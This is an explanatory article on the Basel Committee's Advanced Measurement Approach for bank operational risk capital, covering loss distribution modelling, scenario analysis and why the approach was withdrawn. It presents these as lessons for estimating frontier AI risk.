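# What the withdrawal of Basel's operational risk models teaches about estimating AI risk

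## What was the Advanced Measurement Approach?

The Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) was an option in international banking rules that let a bank use its own statistical model to set part of its capital requirement, the minimum shareholders' funds it must hold to absorb losses. That part covers operational risk, which means losses from fraud, lawsuits, processing errors, system failures and similar events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, introduced the AMA in 2004 and decided in 2017 to abolish it. The Committee agrees on standards, which its members then write into national rules.

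### Why banks hold capital

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose a bank has made loans of £100 million, using £92 million from depositors and £8 million from shareholders. The shareholders' £8 million is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay £5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to £3 million and the bank can still repay every depositor. If they fail to repay £10 million, the bank owes more than it owns. Capital is therefore often described as a cushion against unexpected losses, as in the Bank of England's *What is capital?*. *Bank capital and liquidity*, by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that capital is a source of funding, which the bank has lent out along with the depositors' money, and warns against picturing it as money set aside in a vault.

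Supervisors require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital because a bank's failure hurts people other than its owners and can bring down other banks that deal with it. According to its own history, the Basel Committee set that minimum in July 1988 at 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, found little reasoning behind the 8% and described it in *The Invention of Operational Risk* (2003) as roughly what most banks already held.

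The 1988 rules dealt with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In January 1996 the Committee added market risk, the risk of loss when prices move, and for the first time allowed banks to calculate a capital requirement with their own models. Power thinks this made good sense because supervisors can rigorously test a market risk model against later price movements. The AMA later extended this permission to operational risk, for which nobody had a comparable test.

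### Barings and the new category

The Committee came to define operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal losses, such as fines and settlements, but excludes reputational losses and strategic losses, such as those from launching a product that doesn't sell.

The standard example is Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old that collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, the head of its futures subsidiary in Singapore, was authorized to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which his superiors considered low-risk. For two and a half years he also made unauthorized bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. Because he controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, he could hide his losses in secret accounts. The official inquiry's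 findings are in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives the main figures. Hidden losses were just over £200 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million two months later. Closing out the positions brought the total to £927 million, while the group's capital was about £350 million.

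The inquiry blamed Leeson's loss on an almost total failure of controls, though the loss looked like market risk because markets had moved against him. The inquiry did not think the business had been especially complex. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, recall that bankers could not classify the loss as either market risk or credit risk, and began to use "operational risk" for such cases.

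Power considers that story too neat. The term "operations risk" had been in official use since 1991, and the Committee was already rethinking its 1988 rules. He argues that regulators used Barings, along with a similar scandal at the Japanese bank Daiwa, as the main examples in a discussion that was already well under way. The state of the field three years after the collapse supports his account. For the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998), a working group interviewed about thirty major banks and found no agreed definition of operational risk. Many of the banks defined it as any risk other than market or credit risk. Few measured it regularly, many had no historical record of their own losses, and none could show a clear statistical link between the indicators they tracked, such as audit ratings and error rates, and later losses. Most thought it was too early for supervisors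 to prescribe how to measure it.

The Committee nonetheless proposed in June 1999 to charge capital for operational risk, which, as Shirreff reported in *Risk management*, it still described only as "other risks". Bankers, who thought the quality of management was what counted, feared a crude formula based on turnover or size. According to Power, the Committee first aimed for a charge equal to 20% of existing minimum capital, a ratio it took from observed practice, and later lowered the target to 12%. The Committee thus had a total in mind before most banks could measure the risk. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power cites, suspected that the charge was partly a disguised add-on, to make up for the capital that banks would save by measuring their other risks more finely.

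### The three options of Basel II

The new rules, called Basel II, appeared in June 2004. They set minimum requirements and provided for disclosure to the market and for a supervisory review known as Pillar 2, in which supervisors examine a bank's own assessment of its risks and can demand more capital. The introduction to the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) presents the greater use of banks' own risk assessments as a significant innovation. The full text published by the BIS offers three methods for operational risk.

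The simplest, the Basic Indicator Approach, set capital for operational risk at 15% of a bank's average annual gross income over the previous three years, leaving out years when income was negative or zero. A bank with an average gross income of €1 billion therefore needed €150 million of capital.

Basel II's Standardised Approach (a different formula from the standardised approach of 2017, despite the name) split gross income among eight business lines, each with its own percentage:

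- 18% for corporate finance, for trading and sales, and for payment and settlement
- 15% for commercial banking and for agency services
- 12% for retail banking, for asset management and for retail brokerage

If the same bank earned €600 million in retail banking and €400 million in trading, it needed €72 million for each, or €144 million in all.

Both methods used income as a stand-in for risk, so a bank that doubled its income in every business line doubled its requirement. The requirement did not fall even if the bank halved its fraud losses. The AMA was meant to fix this by setting the requirement at whatever figure the bank's own approved system produced. The Committee encouraged banks to move towards the AMA, and a bank approved to use it could not return to a simpler method without its supervisor's consent.

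Banks also had a financial reason to adopt the AMA. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covered 121 banks from 17 countries, 42 of which used the AMA. Median operational risk capital was 10.8% of gross income at AMA banks and 12.8% at the others. Yet AMA banks reported large losses more often, even after adjusting for size. This may be partly because they tended to have more mature systems for collecting loss data.

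### The standard: one year and 99.9%

To win approval, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that its board actively oversaw operational risk, that an independent unit managed the risk, and that the model was sound and was used in daily management. Auditors had to review the system regularly, and the supervisor monitored it for a trial period before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement. The Committee was much less strict about the mathematics and prescribed no model or type of distribution. It asked for a result comparable to a one-year horizon and a 99.9% confidence level, and for evidence that the model captured severe losses.

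Frequency is the number of loss events in a year, so a cyclist who has three punctures in a year has a frequency of three. Severity is the size of each loss, such as £8 for a puncture that only requires a new inner tube, or £70 for one that also ruins the wheel.

Value-at-risk is a level that losses will exceed only with a stated, small probability. If a commuter's journey takes longer than 90 minutes on one day in a thousand, then 90 minutes is its 99.9% value-at-risk. The number gives no hint of whether the journey on that one day lasts two hours or ten. For a bank, let Z stand for the total of next year's operational losses. The 99.9% value-at-risk is then the smallest amount z that satisfies

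Pr[Z > z] ≤ 0.001,

and an AMA bank needed capital of about that amount. It could subtract the losses it expected in an ordinary year if it showed that it already accounted for them elsewhere. (The Basel text speaks of a "99.9th percentile confidence interval", but the quantity is a single point on the distribution.)

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme events make up much of the total. A household's repair bills may follow this pattern, because one case of subsidence can cost more than decades of minor repairs. Bank losses do too. The participants in the 2008 exercise reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, and the 20 largest made up 29.5% of that sum. Losses of €20,000 or more made up under 2% of the events but about 90% of the total value. A bank's capital requirement therefore depended mostly on events that it had seldom or never experienced.

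### The grid and the four inputs

The Committee sorted losses by the business line in which they arose and by the type of event. Eight lines and seven types give a grid of 56 cells. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a later edition of the same rules, contains examples of each type:

| Event type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Embezzlement; trades that staff deliberately leave unreported |
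| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, damage from hacking |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination claims, injuries to staff |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive sales, money laundering, market manipulation |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software and power failures |
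| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors, missed deadlines, missing legal documents |

Leeson's trades would belong in the cell for internal fraud in trading and sales. In the 2008 data, failures of execution and delivery were the most frequent events, but clients, products and business practices had the largest total losses, because a few firms had very large ones. A bank had to be able to assign its past losses to the grid for its supervisor, but it could choose how closely its model followed the same divisions. If it made separate estimates for different areas, it had to add them up, which amounts to assuming that all the bad years coincide. It could assume less overlap only if it convinced the supervisor that it understood how losses in different areas move together.

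Every AMA model had to use four inputs. The first was the bank's own loss records, covering at least five years, or three when the bank first adopted the AMA. The FDIC (2024), a US bank supervisor, urges banks to consider a longer period, especially where five years contain few extreme losses. A bank could ignore losses below a modest threshold, for example €10,000. For larger losses, it was expected to record the date, any sums recovered and some information about the cause.

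External losses, the second input, came from public sources or from data that banks pooled. They mattered most where a bank faced rare but severe events that its own records might not contain. The bank had to judge whether a loss like another firm's could happen to it, and how large that loss would be given its own size.

In scenario analysis, experts used a structured process to estimate how often a described severe event would happen and how much it would cost. The Committee wanted managers and risk specialists to use external data when making these estimates, and wanted banks to compare the estimates with actual losses over time.

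The last input was called business environment and internal control factors. Loss records describe the bank's past, so these factors were meant to capture what had changed since, such as tighter controls, a larger volume of business or more complicated products. A bank had to justify each factor as a real driver of risk and, where possible, express it as a number.

Each bank decided how much weight to give each input, as long as its method was credible, documented and open to checking. In its 2004 text, the Committee explained this freedom by noting that an estimate of the 99.9% level based mainly on loss data could be unreliable for a business line with a heavy tail and few recorded losses. In such cases, the bank might have to rely more on scenarios and control factors. The Committee therefore recognised the problem with the data from the start and offered expert judgement as the remedy.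 Most banks that used the AMA chose a loss distribution approach, which combines the frequency and severity of losses into a distribution of yearly totals, but they were free to build it in very different ways.

### From approval to withdrawal

The AMA was available to banks for about eight years before the Committee proposed to end it.

- June 2004: the Committee publishes Basel II, with the AMA as its most advanced option for operational risk.
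- End of 2007: the AMA becomes available, a year after the simpler methods.
- October 2014: the Committee proposes a new formula to replace the two methods based on gross income.
- 4 March 2016: in the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it proposes to remove the AMA as well, citing the models' complexity and the lack of comparability between banks.
- 7 December 2017: the Committee's oversight body endorses one standardised approach in place of all three options, with a start date of 1 January 2022, as the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) records.

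The decision was part of a wider move away from banks' own models. Many people had lost faith in reported capital ratios during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) lists reducing variation in banks' risk calculations as a key objective.

Researchers now propose probabilistic risk models for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An AI risk model is a tool for estimating the probability and size of harm from AI, not the AI system itself. Like the AMA, it has to quantify severe events that have rarely or never happened. Some of the reasons for withdrawing the AMA may therefore also apply to AI risk models, while others may be specific to banks and their capital.

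## How did the loss distribution approach turn loss records into a capital figure?

The loss distribution approach (LDA) comes from insurance mathematics. Böcker and Klüppelberg's *Operational VaR* traces it to Filip Lundberg's 1903 work. An insurer faces much the same problem as a bank, since it doesn't know how many claims will arrive next year or how much each will cost.

For one category of loss, or cell, the yearly total is

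S = X(1) + X(2) + … + X(N),

where N is the number of losses in the year and each X is the size of one loss. The usual model assumes that the sizes are independent of one another and of N. A bank with J cells then has a total yearly loss of

Z = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(J).

The modeller had to make a choice at almost every step between the loss records and Z.

### Collecting and sorting the losses

Banks first had to choose which losses to count. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) shows little agreement among 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. The minimum size for recording a loss was below €10,000 at 27 banks and €10,000 or more at nine. Half of the 42 then left some recorded losses out of the model because of their size, and 20 left some out because of their date.

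Banks also disagreed about the size of a given loss. If a clerk sends €1 million to the wrong account and the bank recovers €900,000, the recorded loss could be €1 million or €100,000. Twelve banks used the amount before any recoveries. Eighteen subtracted all recoveries except insurance payments, and six subtracted insurance payments too. For lawsuits, seven banks entered the loss in the model when they discovered it, 11 when they set up a legal reserve, and five only at settlement. A large pending case could therefore raise capital years earlier at one bank than at another.

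The modeller then sorted the losses into cells. Supervisors had their grid of 56, but a bank could draw its own. One bank used a single cell, two used more than 3,000, and nearly half used 20 or fewer. Using fewer cells puts more losses in each, which makes it easier to fit a curve, but it may also group card fraud with lawsuits as if one process produced both. A bank that used many cells could keep the types of loss apart, but most of its cells would have very little data. The Basel Committee suspected that the number of cells depended as much on modellers' preferences as on real differences between banks.

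### Fitting the frequency

Most banks used the Poisson distribution for frequency. It suits events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, such as punctures on a daily commute. If the average is λ losses a year, the probability of exactly k losses is

Pr[N = k] = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The modeller only had to estimate λ, usually by averaging the yearly counts. With λ = 10, a bank has exactly ten losses in about one year in eight, and 20 or more in about three years in a thousand.

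The negative binomial distribution is an alternative to the Poisson that lets the yearly number of losses vary more. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that for heavy-tailed losses this extra variation hardly affects value-at-risk at very high confidence levels, where the average is the only feature of the frequency distribution that matters. The choice of frequency distribution therefore made little difference to the capital figure.

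### Fitting the severity

The severity distribution mattered much more, and the Basel Committee found that banks modelled it in very different ways. The modeller chose a family of curves and then estimated its parameters. The most common method was maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the recorded losses most probable.

The simplest common choice was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the normal bell curve. Its parameter μ sets the scale and σ the spread. With μ = 14 and σ = 2, the median loss is e^14, or about €1.2 million. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^16, or about €8.9 million, because a few enormous losses pull it up. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) reviews the methods that banks and researchers used. Shevchenko notes that the lognormal is easy to fit and often matches the data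 reasonably well overall. But the capital figure depends on the extreme losses, and many modellers thought other curves suited those better.

One of these was the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes only the losses above some high level u. If a loss exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. A mathematical theorem supports this choice: for a wide class of distributions, the losses above u come closer and closer to this form as u rises. A modeller could use the recorded losses as they stood below u and the Pareto curve above it. The difficulty was choosing u. If it is too low, the theorem may not yet be a good guide, and if it is too high, there are few losses left to fit.

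When ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to shift it. According to Shevchenko, Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy found values of ξ that high for some business lines in data that the Basel Committee collected from many banks in 2002.

The g-and-h distribution takes a standard normal variable Y and stretches it:

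X = a + b × [(e^(gY) − 1)/g] × e^(hY²/2)

Here a and b set the location and scale, g the skew, and h the heaviness of the tail. Dutta and Perry of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested this distribution on data from 2004 as an alternative to the Pareto method. If losses follow a g-and-h distribution, the distribution of losses above u approaches the Pareto form extremely slowly as u rises, so a Pareto fit may give the wrong value far out in the tail. Two curves could therefore both fit the recorded losses but give different estimates for larger ones. A later section covers how much this changed the capital figure.

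### Allowing for unrecorded small losses

Banks recorded only losses above a threshold, so their data were truncated. Peters and colleagues simulated a bank with 1,000 losses a year and lognormal severity with μ = 10 and σ = 2. On average, 654 of the losses exceeded €10,000, so a bank with that threshold would leave the other 346 out of its data.

The modeller could correct for this by fitting a curve that describes only losses above the threshold L:

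f(x) / (1 − F(L)), for x ≥ L,

where f is the density of all losses and F(L) is the share below L. The next step was to correct the frequency. In the simulated bank, 65.4% of losses are above the threshold, so the modeller divides 654 by 0.654 and recovers the full 1,000. The yearly totals then come from the complete curve, as *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) describes, including the small losses that nobody recorded.

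One shortcut, the "naive" model, fits an ordinary curve to the recorded losses as if they were complete. Shevchenko found that it typically understates capital significantly, even when the tail is heavy. Small losses add little to the total, but without them the remaining losses look more alike than they should, so the estimate of σ is too low and the tail too thin. The other shortcut, the "shifted" model, moves the whole curve up so that it starts at the threshold. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) explains that this understates frequency and overstates severity, so the effect on capital is not obvious in advance. In Shevchenko's tests, the shifted model did better than the naive one but worse than the full correction.

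The full correction assumes that the missing losses follow the same curve as the recorded ones. A bank with no data below its threshold cannot check this, and Shevchenko advises extreme caution when a large share of the losses is missing.

### Adding other banks' losses

Many cells contained few or no large losses, so banks had to supplement their own records with external data. Vendors sold lists of publicly reported losses, for example those above $1 million, and members of groups such as ORX shared their losses above €20,000. Shevchenko points out that external data typically leave out firms that collapsed, which makes the industry look safer than it was.

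The modeller often scaled external losses to the size of their own bank. One method was to divide the loss by a measure of the other bank's size, such as gross income, and multiply by the same measure for the modeller's bank. A €50 million loss at a bank with an income of €10 billion would then become a €5 million loss at a bank with an income of €1 billion. This method assumes that losses grow in proportion to income.

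The modeller also had to decide how much the external losses should count. Shevchenko lists several ad hoc procedures:

- fit the severity curve to the bank's own and external losses together, but estimate frequency from the bank's own records alone
- take a weighted average of the bank's own frequency and the external one, with a weight chosen by an expert
- mix separate severity curves for internal losses, external losses and expert scenarios (the subject of the next section), again with weights chosen by an expert

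He prefers Bayesian inference, in which the external data supply a starting estimate and the bank's own records gradually take over. In his example, the external data suggest 0.5 losses a year, with a two-thirds probability that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. After T years the estimate becomes

w × (the bank's own yearly average) + (1 − w) × 0.5, with w = T/(T + 6.8).

If the bank has five losses in its first five years, its own average is 1 a year and w is 0.42, which gives an estimate of 0.71 losses a year. After 20 years at the same rate, the estimate would be 0.87. The advantage over the ad hoc methods is that the weight is calculated from a stated degree of uncertainty, though somebody still has to choose that degree. Banks had not settled on a way to mix internal and external data, and one senior risk executive quoted by Shevchenko doubted that anybody knew how.

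### Simulating the yearly totals

With both curves fitted, the modeller could calculate the distribution of S. There is generally no simple formula for it, so the easiest method was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer invents a large number of possible years:

1. Draw a number of losses, N, from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw N loss sizes from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get the total for one simulated year.
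4. Repeat this, say, a million times and sort the totals from smallest to largest.
5. Read off the 99.9% value-at-risk, which for a million years is the 999,001st total.

The modeller had to choose how many years to simulate, and Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000. With too few, the result depends on chance. For a cell with ten losses a year, μ = 14 and σ = 2, even a million simulated years leave a margin of error of about 3% either way. Other numerical methods are usually much faster, but they calculate the same quantity. More computing power makes the calculation more precise, but it doesn't make the fitted curves more accurate.

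### A worked example

For that cell, which averages ten losses a year, the single-loss approximation gives the value-at-risk without simulation and shows where the figure comes from.

When losses have a heavy tail, a disastrous year is almost always a year with one enormous loss, rather than a year with an unusual number of fairly large ones. The probability that the yearly total exceeds some very large amount z is therefore close to the probability that a single loss does. With λ losses a year, this is

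Pr[S > z] ≈ λ × Pr[X > z].

Böcker and Klüppelberg set the left-hand side equal to the probability that the regulator allows, here 0.001, and solve for z:

99.9% value-at-risk ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ),

where F⁻¹(p) is the size that a share p of all losses stay below. With λ = 10, the answer is the 99.99% quantile of the severity curve, the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds. This makes sense, because a bank with ten losses a year takes a thousand years to have 10,000 of them.

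The quantile of a lognormal curve is e^(μ + σq). Here q is 3.719, which a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability of one in 10,000. The quantile is therefore e^(14 + 2 × 3.719), or about €2,044 million.

So far this ignores all the other losses in that terrible year. A correction for the mean adds the expected yearly total, λ × E[X], where E[X] is the mean size of a loss. The full approximation is

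99.9% value-at-risk ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ) + λ × E[X].

| Quantity | € million |
|---|---|
| Median loss | 1.2 |
| Mean loss | 8.9 |
| Expected total for a year (10 × 8.9) | 89 |
| Loss that one in 10,000 exceeds | 2,044 |
| 99.9% value-at-risk (2,044 + 89) | 2,133 |

Peters and colleagues report the same €2,133 million. This is 24 times the cell's average annual loss, and 96% of it comes from a single point on the severity curve. If the supervisor lets the bank subtract its expected losses, the subtraction cancels the correction, and the capital figure is the loss at that point.

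According to *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012), the correction for the mean began as a heuristic argument, and a more rigorous analysis of the tail leads to a similar term. The correction applies only if the mean is finite, so it can't be used for the heaviest Pareto tails.

The approximation works well in this example. Peters and colleagues checked it against a simulation of ten million years and found it only 0.23% too low for ten losses a year and σ = 2. It was 8.7% too low with σ = 1, which gives a much lighter tail. In *Can the single-loss approximation method compete with the standard monte carlo simulation*, Hess also found that the approximation was very accurate for a heavy-tailed lognormal curve but significantly too low for a gamma distribution with a medium tail.

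The share of value-at-risk that comes from a single quantile also depends on the number of losses. With 1,000 losses a year and the same σ of 2, the expected total makes up about 35% of value-at-risk, compared with 4% here. The single quantile dominates in cells where losses are rare and the tail is heavy. According to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), estimating that quantile alone is usually enough for the heavy-tailed curves that banks commonly used.

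### Adding up the cells

The last step was to combine the cells, either by adding their value-at-risk figures or by using an approved model of how their losses move together. The choice could make a large difference. Suppose the ten losses a year in the example come from two cells with five each and the same severity curve. Peters and colleagues put the value-at-risk for five such losses a year at €1,473 million, so adding the two cells gives €2,946 million. But if the cells are independent, together they behave like the original cell with ten losses, and the figure is €2,133 million again. This 28% reduction is called a diversification benefit. It arises because the worst years of independent cells rarely coincide.

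The number of cells also affected the capital figure. In this example, a bank that puts all ten losses in one cell gets the lower figure without having to defend any assumption about dependence, because the model already treats losses within a cell as independent. The Basel Committee warned that, for this reason, models with few cells tend to produce lower capital figures.

Banks that modelled dependence explicitly often used a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. For two cells,

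Pr[S(1) ≤ s and S(2) ≤ t] = C(F₁(s), F₂(t)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the distributions of the two yearly totals and C is the copula. In a simulation, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, and this number says how bad the cell's year is. A draw of 0.99 means a year worse than 99% of years. If the draws are unrelated, the cells are independent. If every cell always gets the same draw, all the bad years coincide, and the result equals the simple sum. A copula can produce anything in between.

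The modeller had to choose the type of copula and the strength of the link. The most common type was the Gaussian copula, which takes the link from correlated normal variables and is easy to calibrate and simulate. The choice of what to link could matter more than the type of copula. The most popular method linked the number of losses in different cells. But a year with very high losses usually gets them from one enormous loss, and two cells that both have many losses need not both have an enormous one. Shevchenko reports that even a perfect link between the numbers of losses creates only a fairly weak link between the yearly totals. A bank could therefore assume that its cells always had many losses in the same years and still keep most of the diversification benefit. Linking the yearly totals directly allows any degree of dependence, but a bank with only a few years of data had to split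 them into shorter periods, such as quarters, to estimate the link.

Reductions of around 20% were not uncommon, according to Shevchenko. The Basel Committee wanted banks to include a margin of caution because they had little evidence on whether extreme losses occur together.

With the heaviest tails, even adding up the cells' value-at-risk figures is not cautious. In Böcker and Klüppelberg's formula for a Pareto tail, value-at-risk is proportional to λ^(1/α), where α is 1/ξ, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. They cite Moscadelli's estimates of α, which ran from about 0.7 to 1.7. With α = 0.8, two equal and independent cells have a combined value-at-risk about 19% higher than the sum of their separate figures, so a bank that adds up its cells holds too little capital by its own model.

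## How did banks use scenario analysis where loss records ran out?

Banks had recorded hardly any of the very large losses that drove the capital figure. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of guidelines for the AMA, covers three years of records from 41 AMA banks. Those records contained fewer than 40 losses above €100 million, or less than one per bank on average.

Short records can also mislead. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, imagine a once-in-a-century event that happens by chance in the first two years of a bank's records. Going by the records alone, the bank would expect it every two years. If the bank then introduces a control that prevents such events, years will pass before the records reflect the improvement. Scenario analysis was meant to fill these gaps with the judgement of people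 who knew the business.

### Inside a scenario workshop

Suppose a bank wants to estimate its losses from failures of its payment system.

The risk team first chooses which events to consider. Dutta and Babbel (2010) report in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital* that other firms' losses were the main source of ideas at every financial institution. In their example, a bank learns that a competitor lost $50 million to fraud. It compares the circumstances with its own and concludes that it could lose $20 million in a similar way about once in ten years. The scenario consists of the event's description, frequency and cost.

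The team then prepares evidence for the participants. The Basel Committee surveyed 42 AMA banks and found that 38 used their own loss records for this, 38 used external losses, and 17 used financial indicators.

Next, the team asks managers for their estimates. Thirty-eight of the banks held workshops with several people or business units, 29 held individual meetings and eight sent questionnaires. Nedim Baruh, who runs operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase, says in the sponsored interview *Industrialising the challenge process* that experts in the early sessions mostly gave their opinions on how much an event would cost.

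Banks estimated scenario losses in different ways. Of the 65 banks that submitted scenarios to the Basel Committee's 2008 data exercise, 34 used a single cost and a single frequency for each event. Another 18 estimated the cost at several percentiles, such as the amount that 99% of such events would stay below. The remaining 13 divided costs into ranges and estimated how often a loss would fall in each. In the payment example, the managers might expect one serious failure a year, typically costing €2 million and at worst €50 million.

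A second team then challenges these answers. It might ask why the worst case isn't €100 million, or whether anybody has tested the backup system. A risk control function reviewed the scenarios at 39 of the 42 banks, auditors did so at 35, and colleagues from other parts of the business at 18. The Basel Committee noticed that risk control staff often also helped to run the scenario process, so the reviewers weren't always independent.

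Finally, a modeller converts the answers into a distribution. One failure a year becomes a Poisson distribution with λ = 1. For severity, Dutta and Babbel describe a method that places the typical cost at the 50th percentile and the worst cost at the 99th or higher. With a lognormal curve and the 99th percentile, this gives two equations:

e^μ = €2 million and e^(μ + 2.326σ) = €50 million.

The solution is μ = 14.5 and σ = 1.38. On this curve, one failure in 1,000 costs more than €144 million. But if the modeller takes "worst" to mean the 99.9th percentile, σ falls to 1.04 and the one-in-1,000 loss falls to €50 million. With one failure a year, that loss makes up nearly all of the 99.9% value-at-risk. The same answers from managers can therefore produce capital figures that differ almost threefold, depending on how the modeller interprets "worst".

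### Adding scenarios to the loss data

The simplest way to use a scenario was to add it to the loss records as if it had happened. Twelve of the 42 banks in the survey did this with individual scenarios. Dutta and Babbel explain that this method can overstate how often a loss occurs. If a bank with five years of records adds a $20 million loss that it expects once in ten years, the model treats it as a once-in-five-years loss. By the same arithmetic, a once-in-1,000-years scenario would get 200 times its intended frequency. Some early attempts produced absurd capital figures, such as 1,000 times the value of the firm. Regulators then relaxed some of their requirements and suggested that banks use external losses in the model instead.

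Dutta and Babbel put the scenario and the loss records on the same timescale. For a once-in-ten-years scenario, the modeller uses the bank's five years of losses to simulate ten years, and adds the scenario only if losses of its size occur too rarely in the simulation. An added scenario changes the severity curve less at a bank that has more losses. A once-in-ten-years event is one loss in 200 at a bank with 20 losses a year, but one in 500 at a bank with 50.

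They call this a change-of-measure approach, after the mathematical term for replacing one set of probabilities with another over the same outcomes. In the cell from the previous section, with ten losses a year, μ = 14 and σ = 2, the fitted curve produces a loss of €500 million or more about once in 78 years. If managers expect one every 25 years, they are treating such losses as 3.1 times as likely as the fitted curve implies. If they expect one every 100 years, the scenario adds nothing. The bank can therefore see how far each scenario moves its estimate. The method prevents the model from distorting the managers' frequency, but it can't show whether that frequency was sensible.

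### Updating an expert's estimate

Shevchenko and Wüthrich use the same Bayesian updating as for external data, but an expert provides the starting estimate, or prior. The expert must give a best guess and say how uncertain it is.

Suppose a fraud specialist expects a certain kind of fraud once in five years, but thinks the true rate could well be anywhere from once in 20 years to once in two and a half. A gamma distribution with α = 2 and β = 0.1 fits this opinion. Its mean is α × β = 0.2 frauds a year, and it puts a probability of about 82% on that range. If the bank then has k frauds in n years, the updated estimate is

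(α + k) / (1/β + n).

The specialist's opinion thus counts for as much as ten years of records with two frauds. If the bank has three frauds in the next five years, the estimate becomes (2 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.33 frauds a year, or one every three years. Based on the five years of records alone, it would have been 0.6 a year. If there are no frauds in those five years, the estimate falls to 0.13 a year, or one every seven and a half years.

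A more confident specialist might have chosen α = 20 and β = 0.01, which has the same mean but gives the specialist's opinion the same weight as 100 years of records. Three frauds in five years would then raise the estimate only from 0.2 to 0.22. The result depends heavily on how certain experts say they are, and people are often overconfident.

With the same severity curve as before, the increase from 0.2 to 0.33 frauds a year also raises capital, measured by the 99.9% value-at-risk, from about €210 million to about €296 million. Shevchenko and Wüthrich update the severity curve in a similar way. Their simplest version updates μ but treats σ as known, although σ has more influence on extreme losses.

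Later work added a third source. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) uses industry data as the prior and updates it with the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) states that the usual calculation requires the experts to form their opinions independently of the bank's recorded losses. In the survey, 38 of the 42 banks broke this condition by using those losses as an input to their scenarios. If such a bank then combined its experts' opinions with the same losses, it would count the losses twice.

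### Models built mainly on scenarios

Some banks made scenarios the core of their models. A group coordinated from Dresdner Bank wrote *Implementing a scenario-based AMA*. The group's members included Barclays, Lloyds TSB, the Royal Bank of Scotland and Japan's UFJ Holdings. In the Basel Committee's survey, four of the 42 banks based their models on scenarios alone.

Such a model can simulate years as the loss distribution approach does, but it draws the losses from the scenarios. Dutta and Babbel criticise a version that gives each scenario a fixed loss amount, because it can only produce losses of the sizes someone wrote down.

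Twelve banks ran separate calculations for scenarios and for loss data. According to Dutta and Babbel, the scenario figure was typically much higher, and banks picked a number between the two, often by judgement alone. In draft guidelines, the Basel Committee warned against arbitrary weights of this kind and asked banks to test how much different weights would change the result.

### How much practice varied

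The 65 banks in the Basel Committee's data exercise submitted 9,687 scenarios. The median bank used 115, but a quarter used 41 or fewer and a quarter used 600 or more. The typical bank's largest scenario was a loss of about €65 million, and the middle half of banks ranged from €25 million to €318 million. Estimates for unauthorised trading, which destroyed Barings, ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion. Much of this spread may reflect real differences in the banks' size and business.

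Banks also gave scenarios very different weights. In the Basel Committee's survey, 31 banks reported that scenarios contributed directly to their capital figure, and the median contribution was 55%. The next table compares regions. The number of scenarios covers the wider group of 65 banks, and the other columns cover only AMA banks.

| Region | Losses of €5 million or more per bank, over three years | Median number of scenarios | Median contribution to capital |
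|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.6 | 673 | 84% |
| Australia | 4.4 | 204 | 50% |
| Europe | 17 | 95 | 64% |
| North America | 32 | 71 | 33% |

Japanese banks had few large losses, so they had little choice but to rely on scenarios. But scenarios also counted for about twice as much in Europe as in North America, although the Basel Committee considered the two regions' loss data reasonably comparable. The Committee thought supervisors' different attitudes to the models might be part of the reason. Two banks with similar risks could therefore hold different amounts of capital because their supervisors trusted different kinds of evidence.

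### Biases in the estimates

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes errors of reasoning from the effects of wanting a particular answer. Scenario workshops were vulnerable to both, as are the expert estimates in some AI risk models.

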